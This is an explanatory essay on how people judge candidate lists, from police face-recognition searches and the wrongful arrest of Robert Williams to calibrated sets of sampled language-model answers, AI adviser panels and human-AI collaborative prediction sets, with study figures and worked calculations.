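White and colleagues studied face lists in random order, so rank couldn't mislead anyone. Their task came from the Australian Passport Office, which searches its database to find out whether an applicant already has a passport under another name. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and eight candidates that software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring candidate with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or decide the applicant wasn't there.

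| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check lists as one of many duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists, slightly more often than the untrained people or the passport officers were. In a separate experiment without the time limit, students were right on 45% of lists for adults and 39% of lists for children.

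When the applicant was absent, the specialists made about 25 percentage points fewer errors than the other groups. When the applicant was present, they found the right photograph about 18 points more often. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else, so their advantage came from choosing fewer wrong people. Because there were only seven specialists, the size of this advantage is uncertain, and it could come from talent as much as training. Among the passport staff, years of service were not clearly related to accuracy.

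Some of the lists may have been harder than real ones. The researchers inserted the applicant's earlier photograph even if the software wouldn't have ranked it in the top eight, and for adults the two photographs were almost ten years apart on average.

### When most lists contain no match

True matches are far rarer in passport work than in this experiment, so a candidate chosen there is much less likely to be the right person. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

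*Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (Route Fifty, 2018), written by one of the researchers, reports that the average person chose a wrong face 40% of the time. The following rates are invented, but they fit that figure and the overall accuracy of untrained people. If the right person is on the list, people choose that person 50% of the time, someone else 25% and nobody 25%. If the right person is absent, they choose someone 55% of the time.

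Suppose that half of 1,000 lists contain the right person. From those 500 lists, people choose the right person 250 times and a wrong person 125 times. From the other 500, they choose a wrong person 275 times. Only 250 of their 650 choices, or 38%, are correct. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of lists that contain the right person. The calculation for specialists uses assumed rates of 68% correct and 5% wrong choices when the right person is on the list, and 30% wrong choices when the right person is absent.

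| Lists containing the right person | Chosen candidates who are right, untrained people | Chosen candidates who are right, specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 89% |
| 50% | 38% | 66% |
| 10% | 9% | 20% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The last row overstates false alarms, because staff who almost never see a match would learn to choose a candidate less often. They would probably also miss more real matches. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people checking photo IDs detected mismatches less reliably when mismatches were rare.

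### Rank, resemblance and expectation

The fingerprint experiment shows that people treat a high rank as evidence, but numerical scores seem to have a weaker effect. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the public a picture of a robber and three candidates with randomly assigned "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as more similar to the robber (4.2) than the one with a score of 84 (3.2). But they picked all three as the robber about equally often.

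Resemblance is a problem even without ranks or scores, because a search picks out the wrong people who look most like the right one. If one person in 100,000 looks enough like the probe to fool an examiner, a database of 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of containing such a lookalike, while a database of a million contains about ten. White and colleagues suggest that this is why their participants did worse than people in an earlier study, who made errors on 30% of line-ups that researchers had assembled from a much smaller collection. Fingerprint searches have the same problem. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield. Reviewers blamed the error on "unusual similarity" between the prints as well as confirmation bias, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023).

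People may also choose somebody because they expect a match to be there. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, participants believed that software had identified the candidates as possible matches. The robber was never among the candidates, and participants could answer "none of them", but 74% chose somebody, as did 57% in a second task with different faces. The faces weren't especially similar, so resemblance alone is unlikely to explain these choices.

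In the second task, participants saw random biographical details instead of scores. Of the 84 people who chose a candidate, about half picked the man described as having committed similar crimes. Another 22 picked a man who was supposedly in prison at the time of the robbery, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully. Most participants also did badly on an attention check. To measure the effect of expectation properly, researchers could show everyone the same lists but tell some people that most lists contain no match.

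### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* calls his arrest the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match. Much of what follows comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which presents Williams's side. The city settled without admitting liability.

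The probe was a blurred still from a security camera, showing a man in a baseball cap. Coulson, who ran the search, testified that the right person is usually in the top 25 when the probe is clear, and that she typically checks up to 150 candidates when it is poor. She was turning a fixed list into a variable-size one by hand, but without any measured coverage. When the image was worse, she looked at more wrong people and had less detail to help her reject them.

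Coulson selected an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The Michigan State Police's *Investigative Lead Report Supplemental Information* (2024) records that a hat hid the forehead and eyebrows and that hair hid the chin and jawline. It describes the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair as appearing "consistent". She wrote such notes only for candidates who became leads, so they don't show how close the other candidates came.

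According to the complaint, the Detroit police received only Williams's name and photograph, with no score and no other candidates. His newer licence photograph was also on file, but the search hadn't returned it as a likely match. The report stated in capital letters that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

A detective then put Williams's current photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She hadn't witnessed the theft. She had only watched the camera footage, and the police had already told her about the face match. The detective's warrant request mentioned the match and her choice but left out these facts about her. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

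The search supplied Williams's name, and nothing else had connected him with the theft. But the detective never saw the candidate list, so its order and length couldn't have misled him. He would have had more reason for doubt if he had been told, along with the name, that the examiner had picked one of several hundred photographs using a partly hidden face. The arrest also depended on the line-up and the incomplete warrant request.

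The line-up added little evidence, because a face search selects people who resemble the person in the footage. Anyone who then compares the footage with six photographs is likely to pick the same lookalike, whether or not he is guilty.

### Shuffled lists, shorter lists and second reviews

Stewart and Kukucka recommend shuffling the candidates and hiding the scores, or revealing the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision. This should prevent errors caused by a candidate's rank. But White and colleagues' participants made many errors with shuffled lists, so shuffling alone can't be enough. Shuffling also slows examiners down, since most fingerprint matches would otherwise be at the top.

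Some experimental evidence favors shorter lists. Stewart and Kukucka cite *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) as showing that longer lists reduce people's accuracy. However, a shorter list omits any true match that ranks below the cutoff, which is more likely when the probe image is blurred.

A second examiner, who preferably doesn't know what the first one decided, can catch some wrong choices. At the specialists' rates above, two examiners working independently would both choose a wrong person from 9% of lists without a match, compared with 30% for one examiner. They would also agree on the right person in 46% of lists that contain one, compared with 68% for one examiner. Real examiners' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a close lookalike can fool both. Gibb and Riemen stress that missed matches matter too, since an offender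 the police miss may commit more crimes.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding people who can't be the culprit, such as someone who died before the crime. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches. An agency that did both could measure how often its staff choose wrongly and how often they miss a match.

### Rules in 2025 and 2026

Detroit's current rules come from the Williams settlement, which is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The court can enforce them until June 2028. Police may run face searches only for serious violent crimes and the most serious home invasions. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead, though the directive doesn't say that the second examiner must work blind. Every lead report must warn that the result is always false if the suspect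 has no photograph in the database. Officers also need independent evidence before an arrest, and a face match combined with a line-up isn't enough.

Elsewhere in the United States, Stewart and Kukucka found little regulation or standardisation in 2025. Courts are beginning to set limits. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arresting someone solely on an uncorroborated AI match. The ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue. According to the complaint, the police department's own policy already treated face matches only as leads, but as in Detroit, the written warning apparently wasn't enough to prevent the arrest.

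CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges in a lawsuit that police in Fargo, North Dakota, treated a face match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

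### Could a search return an empty list?

A score threshold would make the length of the list informative. The software would return a variable-size set containing every candidate whose similarity score reached the threshold. If it reported unusable images separately, an empty list would mean that nobody in the database resembled the probe closely enough. Empty conformal sets, by contrast, can come from either a confident or an uncertain model.

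None of the experiments above tested such a threshold on people, but the earlier calculation shows how much it could help. Suppose that 10% of lists contain the right person, and that a threshold empties 90% of the lists without a match but also removes 10% of the true matches. Even if untrained people chose somebody from every remaining list that lacked the right person, about 27% of their choices would be right, compared with 9% without the threshold.

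The designer would need to calibrate the threshold on two kinds of search:

- **People known to be in the database.** To keep the right person on the list in 95% of such searches, the designer could run 1,000 of them, sort the right person's scores and set the threshold at the 50th lowest.
- **People known not to be in it.** To return an empty list in at least 90% of such searches, the designer could record the highest score from each of 1,000 searches, sort these scores and set the threshold just above the 901st lowest.

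One threshold might meet both targets with clear photographs, but with blurred ones the two groups of scores may overlap too much for any threshold to do so. The designer then has to accept more missed matches or more false candidates, or refuse to search with such images, as Detroit's rules already require for unsuitable probes. The second calibration also goes out of date as the database grows, because each added photograph could be a high-scoring lookalike.

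Suitable calibration cases would be hard to find. The designer needs to know who is in each probe, so would usually have to use solved cases or posed photographs, which may be clearer than the images in unsolved cases. The stated coverage would then be higher than the actual coverage in the searches where police most need help. A single threshold could also produce many more false candidates for some groups than for others. The Williams complaint cites US government tests in which false matches were up to 100 times as common for people from some countries as for people from others. The designer would have to measure false candidates separately for each group.

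## Several candidate answers from language models

A language model writes its candidate answers, whereas a face search retrieves existing photographs. A free-text question has no fixed list of labels for a classifier to score. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so five texts may contain only two candidates. Many commercial models also don't expose their internal probabilities.

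Designers can get several candidate answers from a language model by asking it the same question more than once. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can differ. Software collects the answers and treats the distinct ones as candidates.

### A calibrated list of sampled answers

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, combines repeated sampling with split conformal prediction. The method has five steps:

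1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in the main tests).
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. "42", "42.0" and "The answer is 42" count as one candidate.
3. Rank the candidates by the number of samples in each group.
4. Do this for a set of calibration questions. The conformal score of each question is the rank of the right answer, or infinity if no sample was right.
5. Find the threshold in the usual way, and show that many of the highest-ranked candidates for each new question.

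Suppose there are 19 calibration questions, each scored by the right answer's rank in frequency. The right answer ranks first for 15 of them, second for two and third for one. For the last question it never appears, so the score is infinite. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the 16th-lowest score (20 × 0.8 = 16), which is 2, so people see the two most frequent answers. For 90% it is the 18th-lowest, which is 3, and for 95% it is the 19th-lowest, which is infinite.

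Mouzouni also reverses the calculation to find the coverage that the top answer alone can support. In the example, this is 15/20, or 75%. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it was 94.6% on school arithmetic problems. A person can estimate this coverage by marking 50 to 100 top answers as right or wrong, which takes much less work than writing reference answers.

This is a calibrated top-k list, because the threshold is the same for every question in a task. A list is shorter only when the samples contain fewer distinct answers than the threshold allows. Mouzouni also describes a version, still untested, that adds up the candidates' frequencies, much as APS adds up model scores, so that lists grow when the samples are scattered.

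Grouping is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options, but longer texts may require a second language model to decide which answers match. According to Mouzouni, grouping mistakes only make the lists longer and don't invalidate the coverage guarantee. However, the guarantee applies to groups rather than to the texts people read. If the right answer is "42" but the software wrongly groups it with "48" and displays "48", the list contains the right group but doesn't show the right answer.

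### When no sample is right

Mouzouni proves that coverage reaches the target for exchangeable questions, however biased the model is. This guarantee holds only if an infinitely long list counts as containing every possible answer, because calibration cannot add an answer that the model never wrote. A real list ends with the last distinct answer in the samples.

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 with a target of 90%.

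| Task | Threshold | Average list length | Realised coverage | Questions with no right answer in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2 | 1.32 | 70.7% | 26.8% |
| Film recommendations | 2 | 1.10 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Exam questions | 2 | 1.11 | 83.8% | 15.2% |
| School arithmetic | 1 | 1.00 | 95.6% | 2.4% |
| General questions | 1 | 1.00 | 97.6% | 0.5% |

Coverage was below its target on the three tasks where the model's samples often included no right answer. Among questions with at least one right sample, coverage was 96.7% or higher on every task. This doesn't help someone reading a list, because they can't know whether their question is one of these.

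Agreement between the samples doesn't guarantee a right answer either. With a threshold of 2, a list has only one candidate if all ten samples agreed, so the average length of 1.11 means that they agreed on about 89% of the exam questions. The other 11% had two candidates. The second candidate was right for 4% of all questions, so at most 7% had two wrong candidates. Since 16.2% of all lists lacked the right answer, the model must have given the same wrong answer ten times on at least 9% of the exam questions. The same calculation gives at least 13% for film recommendations.

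More samples can make this worse. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. That wrong answer will be the majority in about 63% of sets of ten samples and about 97% of sets of 100.

The tests also provide little evidence about lists of free text, and nobody in them had to pick an answer from a list. The exam questions and film recommendations were multiple choice. For programming and general questions, the software used test programs or a second model to sort the samples into two groups, right and wrong, which can't serve as a list of answers for a person to choose from. Only the arithmetic problems had open answers that the software grouped by content, and GPT-4.1 needed just one candidate for those.

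### Disagreement as a warning

People who see several samples can notice when the answers conflict. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) had 252 people read one or more passages that a language model had written in reply to a question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The gain in understanding was clearest for people who read two passages rather than three.

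Inconsistency can also help within a single response. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contradicted themselves.

Disagreement of this kind is an uncalibrated measure of uncertainty. The number of different answers depends on how many samples the software takes, how much randomness the model's settings allow and how finely the software groups the texts. When it shows three conflicting passages, it doesn't state the probability that one of them is right. The size of a calibrated set also depends on the designer's choices, but the procedure that produces the set has a known average coverage.

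### Panels of AI advisers

The clearest evidence on how people respond to agreement comes from Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*. They recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site for an experiment with panels of one, three or five AI advisers. Each person worked on one of three yes/no tasks, using short profiles of real people:

- whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year
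- whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
- whether somebody at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again

For each of 50 profiles, participants gave a first answer, read each adviser's prediction and explanation, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were decision trees (simple models that predict through a series of yes/no questions) rather than language models, but GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 profiles.

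Before they saw any advice, people were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median final accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. Panels of five were not significantly better than a single adviser on either task, and panel size made no clear difference on the reoffending task. Each group had fewer than 35 people, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

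If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, so adding members probably helped the real panels less than this. Repeated samples from one model are likely to share errors too.

Agreement mattered much more than panel size. The table shows what people with three advisers did when the majority contradicted their first answer.

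| | Advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority's answer | All agreed | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| | Split 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Switched when the majority was right | All agreed | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| | Split 2 to 1 | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | All agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| | Split 2 to 1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

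When people judged incomes, a unanimous panel made them 44 percentage points more likely to accept a correction and 39 points more likely to give up a right answer. They evidently treated agreement as a reason to follow the panel, but could hardly tell when that agreement was misleading. Tsuchiya and Baba call this response over-reliance, but some of it was sensible because unanimous panels were usually right.

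A single dissenter in a panel of five made people less likely to switch on reoffending (38%, against 67% with a unanimous panel) and dating (42% against 65%). The drop on incomes, from 88% to 74%, wasn't significant. People's final answers were more accurate than their initial ones on all three tasks when the panel split 4 to 1, but on none when it split 3 to 2. People also became less confident after a 3 to 2 split on incomes and reoffending.

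Like variable-size prediction sets, these panels show different numbers of candidates. With only two possible answers, a unanimous panel shows one and a split panel shows both. A split panel therefore always contains the right answer, and adds only the vote count and the explanations. People did rely more on unanimous panels, as one would hope with variable-size sets, but nobody had calibrated the panels. Agreement also wasn't assigned at random, and the advisers were more likely to agree on some profiles than others, so easier cases may explain part of the difference in reliance.

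### One wrong answer and "I don't know"

When answers are free text, a person who doubts all the candidates often has no list of other labels to search. They can think of their own answer or say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how a single AI answer affects that choice, but did not test sets of answers.

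The five experiments had 3,132 participants and used the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose these questions because a language model called Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, with 310 people, participants could ask for AI advice on each question, and the advice was always one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier. People without access to advice declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people with access.

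Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. In another experiment, where it appeared automatically, the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without advice rated theirs at 30 out of 100 on average, and people with access to advice rated theirs at 76.

Access to the advice reduced correct answers as well as admissions of ignorance. In the third of the four numbered studies, people without the advice answered 28% of questions correctly and declined to answer 32%, so they got about 40% wrong. People with access to it answered 11% correctly, declined 2% and got about 87% wrong.

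Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with access to advice declined to answer 8% of the time and were right 16% of the time. They still lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without advice lost half a cent.

These results are an extreme case, because the advice was almost always wrong and participants had no warning. With a model that is usually right, answering more often would be reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues had three recorded answers to each question but showed each person only one. Showing all three would test whether seeing disagreement makes people more willing to say they don't know. If the three answers agreed, the results from the adviser panels suggest that people would be even harder to dissuade.

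### Sets that a person and an AI build together

A person can make the first proposal instead of judging a finished list. In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation*, by Lu, Qu and Gurevych (2026), a reviewer of a scientific paper writes a brief judgement, such as "The novelty of this paper is good", and a language model expands it into one or more possible comments. Lu, Qu and Gurevych propose using conformal prediction to keep the number of comments small. In a study with six reviewers and 81 comments, the reviewers accepted 73% straight away. They found it helpful to have several candidates, but said that reading them took more mental effort.

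*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* gives a formal version for questions with a fixed list of labels. The person names a few candidates, and the AI removes some and adds others. There are two targets:

- If the person's candidates include the right answer, the AI should rarely remove it. Removing it is a form of counterfactual harm.
- If the person's candidates lack the right answer, the AI should add it in a chosen share of cases.

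The smallest sets that meet both targets come from two cut-offs on a label's probability, one for labels the person proposed and one for all other labels. Suppose a label the person proposed stays if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.02, and any other label is added only if its probability is at least 0.30. The person proposes A and B, and the model gives A 0.05, B 0.01, C 0.70 and D 0.24. The final set is {A, C}. A is included and D is not, even though D has a higher probability, because the person proposed A.

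To set the cut-offs, the designer divides the calibration cases by whether the person's candidates included the right answer, then runs split conformal prediction on each group. Each guarantee holds on average within its group.

One test used the noisy photographs from the experiments on strict systems. For the noisiest photographs, pairs of labels built from people's earlier answers contained the right label 80.1% of the time. The AI was set to keep 95% of the right answers in these pairs and recover 70% of those people had missed. (The paper's table labels the 70% as the permitted failure rate, but its coverage figures fit only a 70% recovery rate.) In 1,000 cases, the AI would remove about 40 right answers and add about 139, which raises coverage to 90%. The average set also shrank from 2 candidates to 1.49, compared with 1.65 for the AI alone at the same coverage.

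In a test on artificial medical records, a rule-based program stood in for the human and listed two diagnoses. Its list contained the right diagnosis 87% of the time. Joint sets made with GPT-5 contained it 93% of the time and were shorter. Those made with the weaker GPT-4o also contained it 93% of the time, but had about three diagnoses instead of two. Neither test included a person who could respond to the AI's changes.

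#### Several rounds

*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conversations. In each round the person proposes a set and writes a message, and the AI replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop.

The user also chooses whether the person counts as having had the right answer if they have it in the current round, in two rounds running or at any point so far. The AI makes a harm error if, in any round, the person meets this condition and the AI's set lacks the right answer. A second rule defines the errors where the AI fails to supply a right answer that the person lacks. In the experiments, this rule applied only to the final round.

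A person's later proposals depend on what the AI showed earlier, so calibration on old cases no longer works. The program instead adjusts its two cut-offs after each problem, once the right answer is known. After an error it makes candidates easier to include, and after a success slightly harder. The guarantees hold for any sequence of problems and any human behaviour, but they take time to become useful. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, the proven limit on harm errors is 26% after 100 problems and 7.1% after 1,000.

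The two limits also apply to all problems together, unlike the single-round guarantees. If a person lacks the right answer in 30% of problems, an AI that never supplies it in those cases fails in only 30% of all problems, so it still meets a limit of 50%.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 people and 1,000 problems. Participants looked at a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes it contained, giving a range of three whole numbers, such as 11 to 13. A language model that had a noisier copy of the picture suggested a set. Participants then saw the picture again for half a second and revised their range. The model updated its set, and participants gave a final range.

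In the version with a 5% limit on harm errors, people whose range included the right number abandoned it 5.1% of the time if the AI's sets had kept it and 35.3% if the AI had dropped it. In a version with a looser limit of 30%, people who lacked the right number found it 35.8% of the time if the AI's set included it and 6.4% otherwise. Some of these gaps may arise because the AI made more errors on harder pictures. Comparing the versions avoids that problem because each person was randomly assigned to one. People abandoned right answers more often under the looser harm limit, and they recovered more missed answers when the AI had to supply them more often. But each version had only about 17 people, and no group worked without AI.

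#### Does going first limit anchoring?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer you see. Someone who sees the AI's candidates first may never think of others. If people have to commit to their own candidates first, they use what they know about the case before the AI can influence them, and they have something to compare its suggestions with. But going first could also anchor people to their own guess. In the counting experiment, when people had missed the right number and the AI's set included it, they failed to adopt it almost two thirds of the time.

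Noorani and colleagues don't describe a group that saw the AI's set first, so they didn't test whether the order matters. Other experiments show that answering first isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. The people with panels of advisers answered first, but on the income task they still abandoned a correct answer 79% of the time when all three advisers were wrong. The clinicians who diagnosed skin lesions also answered first, and altered scores still misled them. A direct test would give all participants the same AI sets and randomly assign half the participants to write down their own candidates beforehand.
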